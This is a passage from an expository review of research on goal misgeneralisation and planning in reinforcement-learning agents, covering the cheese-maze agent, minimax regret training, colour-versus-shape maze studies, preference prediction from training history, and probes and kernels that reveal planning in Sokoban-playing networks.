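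These activations may reflect how far the game has progressed rather than encode a target, since they rose each time the agent collected something. Adding a constant would then make the network act as if the blue key were already gone. That would explain the switch to green, but it would not explain why subtracting a constant leads to red, and neither does the analysis.

A cleaner experiment set the activations to zero in the parts of the layer that corresponded to three of the four arms. The agent then always went to the remaining arm. It still avoided the other three when the experimenters shuffled the objects, so the edit controlled where the agent went regardless of which object was there. Most of the results come from a single stage of one network's training, so they mainly show that training can produce arrangements other than the one in the cheese network.

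### Regret and the best possible route

In both maze games, an agent can get a low return even when it plays as well as possible, because the cheese may be out of reach or there may be few chests to open. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* accounts for this by computing the best return available in each level. *Regret* is that best return minus the agent's return, so it is zero when the agent did as well as the level allows.

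In the study's version of the cheese game, the training corner is the top left, and walls are placed at random, so the cheese is sometimes unreachable. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. If the shortest route to the cheese takes *d* steps, the best return is γ<sup>*d*−1</sup>. A standard algorithm finds *d* for every level.

Take a maze of three by three squares with a wall in the middle. The mouse (M) starts at the bottom right, the training corner (X) is at the top left, and the cheese (C) is at the top right:

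```
X . C
. # .
. . M
```

With γ = 0.9 and the cheese two steps away, the best return is 0.9. An agent that seeks the corner and takes the left-hand route gets there in four steps, stays there, and earns nothing, so its regret is 0.9. The table compares this with two variations.

| Position of the cheese | Steps to the cheese | Best return | Return of the corner-seeker | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
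| In the corner | 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| At the top right | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| At the top right, behind two more walls | No route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows the corner-seeker earns the same return, but only in the second row has it done anything wrong.

The researchers also use the game's rules to sort levels. A level does not separate the two goals if every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, as in the first and third rows. The second row separates them because the best route to the corner misses the cheese. An agent that seeks the corner imperfectly might still go up, eat the cheese by accident and end the episode with no regret, so they average over 256 levels. They also set γ to 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduces the return by only about 2%, and regret depends mainly on whether the agent gets the cheese.

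The calculation is harder for keys and chests because the order matters. Each level has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most 3 chests. The program tries all 21,600 possible orders of collecting 3 keys and opening 3 chests, and keeps the one with the highest return.

Regret also suggests a way to train agents. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels distinguish between the goals. An agent that pursues the corner perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce an agent that pursues the corner.

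*Minimax regret* training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible mixtures of levels. Rare separating levels then count in full, because the worst-case mixture for a corner-seeker consists entirely of them. The researchers prove that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns a return within ε of the best possible on any test mixture of those levels.

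Real training methods only approximate this. Those in the study store levels on which the agent has high regret and train on them more often, and some also edit stored levels to make similar ones. In the cheese game, ordinary training on a fixed mixture produced agents that sought the corner until about 10% of levels separated the goals. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The best method, which edited levels and calculated regret from the exact best possible return, succeeded in every game at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

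The failed agents did well on levels that did not separate the goals. On levels that did, they reached the corner more often in the conditions where they earned less from cheese, so they had not simply played badly.

Knowing the exact best return made a large difference in keys and chests. Outside a small game, researchers usually have to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. In levels with few chests, an agent rarely does well by chance, so this estimate is often too low and the regret looks small. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

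When training started without separating levels, a method could succeed only if the edits could create some. The researchers also tested one agent from each training set-up on 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. They found "blind spots", cheese positions where an otherwise reliable agent failed.

### Does the maze agent have two goals?

Mini and colleagues describe their network as pursuing at least two goals, the cheese and the corner. This is well supported as a summary of behaviour, which can be judged without testing the network's internals. The agent reaches both places in unfamiliar mazes, and the layout helps to predict which one it will choose.

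But this sort of behaviour also fits an agent whose only goal is cheese. The agent may fail to detect distant cheese and search the corner because cheese used to be there. Its choice would still depend on distance.

The activation edits are evidence that a failure to see distant cheese does not fully explain why the agent ignores it. When the team wrote a strong cheese signal into all eleven channels, the agent still tended to ignore targets far from its route to the corner, because later parts of the network gave the signal too little weight. However, the cheese circuits that the team had not identified may still have signalled that there was no cheese.

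The internal evidence is also stronger for the cheese than for the corner. For the cheese, it identifies particular channels and shows that they affect the agent's choice. For the corner, it consists only of the top-right vector, which works in one direction and might be a response to the shape of the maze. The claim that the network contains two separate goals is therefore at best half established, and establishing the cheese half took both behavioural and internal evidence. Without the edits, the cheese channels would have shown only that the network detects cheese, and a CoinRun agent can have a coin feature and still run past coins.

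An experimenter could learn more about the corner's role by starting the mouse there, with cheese in plain view elsewhere in the maze. An agent that was only searching for cheese should leave, while one whose goal was the corner should stay. Mini and colleagues did something close to this in one maze, where they mapped the agent's preferred move from every square. From squares near the cheese it went to the cheese, and from the others it headed towards the top right and stopped a little short of the corner. That looks more like an attraction to the area than a search, but the evidence comes from a single maze.

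## Mazes with coloured objects: predicting what an agent will pursue

In the cheese maze, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game where the choice was between an object's colour and its shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that was in a different spot in each maze, so the agent could not rely on the line's position. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it pursued the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

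Training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether it should pursue the colour or the shape. Either choice could therefore be right or wrong, depending on what the designer wanted. The agent's preference for yellow is misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted it to pursue lines. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could have predicted that preference.

### Lines that disappeared

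In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to reproduce the result with the original code and found a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide, so a thin object can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, lines disappeared about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The original agent may therefore often have chosen the gem because it was the only object visible.

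The researchers built a simpler game in which both objects were always visible. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. The objects had pure colours, and touching either one ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

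Skill was measured by the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for random moves. Preference was measured by the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. An accidental baseline came from pairing the yellow line with an invisible object. Agents on their way to the line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so 80% was treated as a full preference.

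### Three channels, and a preference that depends on luck

The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line, and their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, so the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. Most agents in this test were as skilled as before.

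If the agents simply pursued yellow, it should not matter whether the other object was red or green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the difference comes from how the image reaches the network, as three grids of numbers, or *channels*, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Training does not favour any of these options.

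The table shows what an agent would see on a black background if it used only one channel.

| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects | Only the gem |
| Green | Only the gem | Both objects |

An agent that uses only the green channel would choose the gem over the red line because it cannot see the red line. If the line were green, the agent would see two equally bright objects that differ only in shape, and it could well choose the line. The same agent would then appear to choose by colour in one test and by shape in the other.

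Two further experiments support this explanation. The original mazes have textured backgrounds in which some colours are more common than others, which might be why red and green lines gave such different results. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike. They then had these agents choose between a red line and a green line, as an indirect measure of which channel each agent used. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

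One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it probably responded to shape as well as colour. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected all 100 to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, but about half pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

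In another test, these agents could choose between a red line and a blue or green one, and some reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes. An agent that merely ignored the other line should have reached it first by accident more often than these agents did, so they may have been avoiding it, perhaps because they took it for a wall. Yellow contains green, so the same aversion might have driven some agents away from the yellow line, but nobody has tested this.

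Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another unusual agent did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A team that trained only a hundred agents would probably not have found either one.

### Scores for 24 objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) took on the harder task of predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. Their mazes are 8 by 8 squares, each drawn at 16 by 16 pixels. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach it, and an episode ends after 200 steps. Each of the 12 possible goals is red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring.

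The team trained one agent on each goal with PPO. They then trained a copy of each agent further on each of the eight red and black goals, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. They trained another 190 agents with a *distractor* in the maze, an object that has no effect on the reward. This made 298 agents in all.

For the tests, they added one colour (green) and two shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond), bringing the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or about 8.2 million episodes across all agents. The team recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

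To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

If a red cross scores 2, a blue cross 1 and a red ring 0, the agent should choose the red cross over the blue cross with probability σ(1), or 73%, and the blue cross over the red ring equally often. It should choose the red cross over the red ring with probability σ(2), or 88%. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the red cross to the blue cross, the blue cross to the red ring and the red ring to the red cross.

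The team fitted each agent's scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing, excluding near-ties where the two shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Training did not guarantee this consistency, because each training maze rewarded the agent for reaching a single goal object, which does not determine how it should choose between two unfamiliar objects.

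An agent's choices will fit the formula if each object attracts it with a fixed strength, regardless of what else is in the maze, so the result does not mean that the agent compares objects or ranks them internally. The agents were also fairly selective. The average object scored below zero, the score Brown and Young gave to reaching neither object.

### How earlier training shapes later preferences

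The team measured how much an agent valued a single feature, such as redness, by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. They used only the 108 agents that had trained without distractors. On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls are black too. But the relative influence of shape and colour varied with the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds.

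Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and later a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses, so knowing only its latest training was not enough to predict all its preferences.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This is probably because an agent that already pursues red things can reach a red cross without learning what a cross is. In some of these cases, the agent's reward did not even fall when its goal changed.

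The order of the two goals matters when they share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when the cross was the second goal. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces an agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape. It simulates how training would change these numbers:

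1. Start all ten numbers at the same value.
2. Calculate the value *v* of the current goal by adding the value of its colour to the value of its shape. These feature values come from the hidden numbers through a *saliency matrix*, a table of weights that makes some features easier to learn than others. It also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another.
3. Calculate the probability of reaching the goal, π = σ(*v*). If there is a distractor, its value counts against the goal.
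4. Change the hidden numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the objective *J* = π + τ*h*(π).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times. If there is a second stage of training, carry on from the resulting numbers with the new goal.
6. To predict a choice between A and B, calculate their values and give the outcomes "A", "B" and "neither" probabilities in proportion to e<sup>*v*<sub>A</sub></sup>, e<sup>*v*<sub>B</sub></sup> and 1.

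The first part of *J* rewards success. The second part uses *h*(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π), which is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. This part keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and the constant τ sets its strength. Without a distractor, the numbers stop changing when *v* = 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, so *v* is about 1.4 and the success rate is about 81%.

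The method has 57 adjustable constants: the 55 weights in the saliency matrix, τ and the starting value. Brown and Young simulate many agents' training, compare the predictions with the agents' real choices, and adjust the constants to reduce the error. All agents share the same constants, so the prediction for any one agent depends only on its training history.

A simplified calculation shows why the order of training matters. In it, features don't influence one another, all values start at zero, and each stage runs until its goal has a value of 1.4. Training splits the value the goal still lacks between its colour and shape, in proportion to how easily the network learns each. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds.

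If the agent trains on the red diamond first, red gets 1.4 × 4.5/8, or 0.79, and diamonds get 0.61. A red cross is then already worth 0.79, which leaves 0.61 to divide in the second stage. Crosses get 0.41 of that and red gets the rest.

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.79 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
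| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

These values follow the pattern in the real agents. Red gains value from appearing twice, and diamonds keep their value through training on the red cross because nothing in that stage penalises the agent for valuing them. Crosses are worth less than half as much when they come second. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles a standard model of such learning.

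### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young score a prediction by its *KL divergence* from the observed shares. This is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the three outcomes, where *p* is the observed share and *q* the predicted one. A perfect prediction scores 0. If an agent chose A in 80% of episodes, B in 10% and neither in 10%, a prediction of 70%, 20% and 10% would score about 0.04, and one of one-third each would score 0.46.

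The hardest tests used agents trained in ways not covered during tuning. In one, the team tuned the method only on agents with one stage of training, then predicted the choices of agents with two. In another, they tuned it on agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The table compares the method with two simpler versions and with treating every option as equally likely (lower is better).

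| Method | Tuned on all agents | One stage, then predicting two | No distractors, then predicting distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| One-third for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method had roughly half the error of equal guesses on two-stage training and did better still on distractors. Leaving out the first stage of training made the predictions much worse, so an agent's history matters, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their method may not fully capture its effect.

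Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any method that gives each object a single score. Latent policy gradients closed nearly 80% of the gap between the error from equal guesses and that minimum.

The team also measured how often the method picked the preferred object, again leaving out near-ties. It was right 87.7% of the time when the shares included episodes where the agent reached neither object, and 79.0% when they did not. Dropping those episodes cannot change which object is ahead, so the lower figure must come from counting more pairs, presumably ones where the agent seldom reached either object. The 79.0% is also the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% for the Elo scores, which likewise compare only the two objects. An agent's training history is therefore useful for predicting what it will pursue, but less informative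 than watching it choose.

### Why the first studies found colour and the latest found shape

The early preference for colour came partly from how small the objects were in the images. In the largest mazes of 2022, an object still visible after the image was shrunk covered only one to four coloured pixels, so there was little shape to learn. Brown and Young's objects fill a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the agent can always tell a cross from a ring, if only roughly.

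The colours differ too. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent that had learned to find it through only one of them could miss a line of the other colour. Brown and Young's goals were red, blue or black, and their walls were black, so the floor must have been lighter. If it was white, red and blue crosses would both look dark in the green channel, so an agent could recognise the shape in either colour. No one has checked whether this explains the result.

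The average for colour includes black, which is a poor cue in a maze with black walls and has the lowest fitted strength (1.6). Crosses (8.9), rings and pluses (both 6.1) are stronger cues than blue (4.8) and red (4.5), but diamonds (3.5) are weaker than both colours. Shape therefore matters more than colour on average for this set of objects, but not for every shape and colour in it.

Image-recognition studies have also produced conflicting results on whether networks prefer shape or colour. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested a network trained on photographs by having it match an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. The network chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which several features predicted the right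 answer equally well, and every type of network relied mainly on colour. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) warns that some networks may have seemed to prefer shape only because researchers compared it with colour rather than texture. Brown and Young cite the 2017 result as agreeing with theirs, but a general preference for shape cannot be the whole explanation, because experiments can easily produce either preference.

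### What the choices leave unexplained

These experiments show that behaviour alone can be enough to predict an agent's choices quite accurately. An evaluator who has watched an agent choose between some pairs of objects can usually predict its choices between other pairs. An evaluator who knows how similar agents turned out can also make a fair guess from the agent's training history.

They reveal much less about why an agent makes its choices. Neither team examined its networks' activations. Brown and Young's ten numbers compactly describe behaviour, but the networks may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred which channel an agent used from its choices between red and green lines. Blanking out one channel while the agent plays would test this more directly. If an agent finds yellow lines through the green channel, blanking out that channel should leave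 it unable to find them, while blanking out the red one should make little difference.

Chance in training also makes agents harder to predict. Latent policy gradients give the same prediction for any two agents with the same training history, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents in exactly the same way and found that some preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. Brown and Young used one seed for each agent. They argue that their many similar combinations of goals serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. This may be enough to establish the average effect of a colour or a shape, but it does not show how much two agents with the same history would differ. Some of the remaining error may therefore be due to chance, which cannot be predicted from the training history.

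## Sokoban: planning seen in behaviour and found in the network

In the mazes with coloured objects, an evaluator could predict what an agent would pursue without knowing how it chose its moves. Planning, however, is a way of choosing moves, in which the agent works out where several moves would lead before it makes the first. A small maze is a poor test of this because a wrong turn wastes only a few steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a single early push can make a level impossible to finish.

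*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Sokoban with an 8 by 8 grid, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it but cannot pull it, and nothing moves if a wall or another box is in the way. A box in a corner can therefore never be moved. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

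These rewards can tempt an agent into a mistake. In this small example, A is the agent, B a box, X a target and # a wall:

```
. . # # # # #
A B X . . B X
. . # # # # #
. . # # # # #
```

If the agent moves right, it pushes the nearer box onto a target and earns a point at once, but it also blocks the corridor and can never get the other box onto a target. It should walk round, push the nearer box down out of the way, go along the corridor to the far box, and come back.

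### An agent that plays better after waiting

Some game-playing programs plan by design. MuZero, for example, uses a search algorithm to try out moves in a learned model of its game. *Model-free* agents have no such model, but *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced one, called DRC, that does very well at Sokoban. Its network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next. In the version most later work examines, the network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. The memory in each layer is a stack of 32 grids that line up with the board, and the layers mostly pass information between neighbouring squares.

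The 2019 researchers found that the agent solved considerably more levels if they made it stand still for a few steps at the start. Nothing on the board changes during these "thinking steps", so the improvement must come from the extra computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that thinking steps help most on levels whose shortest solutions are long.

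Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and tested it on levels like the one above. The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, and the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half the levels of each length.

A simpler rule than planning moves along the corridor could produce the same result. Suppose the network had learned never to plug a corridor with a box still inside. Information about a box at the far end would take longer to reach the entrance of a long corridor, so the agent would need more thinking steps there even without considering a sequence of moves. The general benefit of waiting is also ambiguous evidence of planning, because a network that starts each level with an empty memory may need a few steps just to take in the board.

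### What would count as planning

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the agent does. The agent may use any method to make its predictions.

This definition is looser than many others. The 2019 paper acknowledges that planning often means deliberating with an explicit model of the environment, which raises the question of whether an agent without one can plan. A DRC agent has no such model, so the strict definition rules out planning before anyone examines the network. Under the looser definition, whether the agent plans is still an open question.

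### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan on the grid, as two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values depend on what the agent does later, so the board alone is not enough to determine them. Sokoban has no randomness, and the trained agent always takes the action it rates highest, so the researchers could let it play a level to the end and then label every square at every earlier step. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

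Each of the main probes receives the 32 activations that a layer stores for one square, and has 32 weights for each of the five values, 160 in all. For each value, it multiplies the activations by that value's weights and adds up the results, then picks the value with the highest total. With only two activations, 0.9 and −0.2, and weights of 2 and 1 for "right", the total for "right" would be 2 × 0.9 + 1 × (−0.2) = 1.6. Training adjusts the weights so that the highest total matches the label as often as possible. A probe this small cannot work out a route, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of that computation.

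A plain count of right answers would flatter the probes. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues instead gave each value an *F1 score*. This combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, for instance) with recall *R* (the share of the true "up" squares that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

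A perfect probe scores 1, and one that never correctly predicts "up" scores 0 for "up". Averaging the five scores gives rare values as much weight as common ones.

As a control, the team trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, which shows what is on each square now. The table gives averages of the scores that Bush and colleagues list for each value. The ranges cover the network's three layers.

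| What the probe receives | Agent's future moves | Future box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Activations, 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The activations for a single square are far more informative than the board around it. Adding the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the scores of the board probes but improves those of the activation probes only slightly, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

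In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain that this kind of control is essential because data can contain a surprising amount of structure that a simple function can read. They count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function can extract the same facts from the input. The Sokoban probes do well by this standard, although a linear probe on the board is a weak baseline. An untrained network, like the one Anand and colleagues probed, would be a useful further control. Bush and colleagues did something similar by training new probes on earlier versions of the agent. The probes' scores rose mostly early in training, so the network's architecture alone does not explain them.

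They also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as probes on the board but did only slightly better. The plan therefore looks more like a map with arrows on it than a list, though the agent could still store a list in a form that a linear probe can't read.

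### Watching the arrows change

Because the probes work at every tick, the researchers could draw the arrows for the whole board and watch them change. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. Computer scientists call searching from both ends *bidirectional search*, and it can be efficient because the two searches meet in the middle.

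The agent also revised its plans. In one level, the arrows showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until those for one box changed to lead to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

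They tested this further with state interventions. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the agent formed a new route round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent changed its plan in three of the five examples they show and kept to the longer route in the other two. The agent also formed plans for levels in which it was not present, though it sometimes lost them after many steps.

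These are chosen examples on hand-built levels, with captions in which the agent "realizes" its plan will not work. Bush and colleagues avoided saliency maps because they can depend on subjective interpretation, but a series of changing arrows carries some of the same risk. They support the pictures with a measurement over 1,000 episodes, in which the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did during five thinking steps, or 15 ticks. This would be expected if the agent used the time to improve its plan.

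### Why a readable plan may be an unused one

A probe can read a fact from activations that have no effect on behaviour. Suppose two units in a network always take the same value, but only one of them affects the choice of action. A probe could read the value equally well from either, so we couldn't tell from its score which one it had used. The arrows might likewise be a by-product of some other process that chooses the moves.

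To find out whether the agent used the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. The weights that a probe has learned for a value also specify a direction among the activations. Adding those weights to the activations at a square should therefore write that value there:

*new activations* = *old activations* + *probe's weights for the chosen value*

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally chose the short route. At every step, they wrote "never" on squares of the short route. They also wrote an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used random weights of similar overall size.

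| Layer | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes steered the agent far more reliably than the random weights, although results for the random weights varied so much between sets that the baseline is only approximate. The agent still completed the level, so the edits had not just confused it. The arrows also changed on squares the team had not edited, and they continued along the long route. In the cheese maze, editing activations had changed the agent's destination, whereas here it changed the route to the same goal.

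Part of the effect comes from marking the short route "never". When the researchers wrote only the arrows, the interventions worked less well, and the drop was much larger for the agent's own path than for the boxes. The percentages for boxes are lower, but they may therefore be better evidence that the agent follows an arrow rather than just avoiding the squares marked "never".

Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. The team wrote an arrow at the corridor entrance, indicating that the agent would later step there. The agent then often pushed the nearer box out of the way and solved the level without waiting. A rule about plugged corridors does not easily explain this, unless the arrow itself serves as the rule's warning signal. Such a rule also would not explain why the agent takes a needlessly long route when the arrows point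 that way.

### When the plans appear in training

If waiting helps the agent because it is planning, the plans and the benefit of waiting should develop together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve with five thinking steps than without them.

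Copies with more readable plans gained more from waiting, and the correlation was strong. Alone, this is modest evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training. The copies that gained most from waiting were also the ones whose arrows became more accurate while they waited. This is more specific evidence because it links the benefit to the plan's improvement, not just its presence. Still, a correlation across copies of one agent cannot show that one caused the other.

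The team found similar signs in agents with different networks. One had a single layer and nine ticks per move. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve only another 0.8% of medium levels. Another had nine layers and one tick per move, and the thinking steps let it solve another 5.3%. A third had no memory, so it had to complete its plan in a single pass through 24 blocks of layers. The probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and those for the agent's moves until about the sixteenth. This would make sense if the network first planned where the boxes should go and then how to get to them.

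### From arrows to the weights that draw them

Probes can locate a plan, but they do not show how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this process in another DRC agent, trained on 10 by 10 boards. They inspected all 96 grids in its memory, which they call channels, and found that many could be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They classed 59 channels as storing paths. Of the other 37, they could not interpret 21.

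To check this division, they erased the values that chosen channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the second group, lowered it by 41.3%.

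The next question was how the paths grow. A *kernel* is a small table of weights that the network applies at every square to combine it with its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that carry out the following process:

1. Weights that respond to the board start short pieces of path beside boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend each piece, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Going straight has larger weights than turning, so paths turn mainly when they cannot continue.
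3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

They tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both stayed active. They also made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, which allowed the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level, far larger than any in its training. Each demonstration involves one level, but the team found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks.

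This process would explain why, in the 2024 paper, the benefit of thinking steps did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. A\* examines positions one at a time, whereas the network extends many paths at once, so the time the network needs should depend more on how long the paths are.

Taufeeque and colleagues also criticise the earlier probes for finding "a predictive, not causal representation". A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, whether or not the channel influences the agent. To compare the two approaches, they tried, over 10,000 moves, to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels directly worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a box probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The criticism therefore matters much more for the agent's movements than for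 the boxes, where the difference is little more than the margin of error. These percentages are not comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who tried to change a whole route instead of a single action.

The kernels encode where a pushed box would end up and which squares would stop it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned model of the game. They go further and call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Someone who reserves "planning" for a full simulation could accept all their measurements and still say the agent doesn't plan, because the kernels extend and erase paths without computing the whole board after each move.

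The agent's internal preferences also differ slightly from its reward. Each step reduces the reward, yet a long path does not have weaker activations than a short one. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. In ordinary play, an agent that compares the total penalties of two paths would look much the same as one that takes whichever path it finishes planning first.

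### Why the game had to supply the answers

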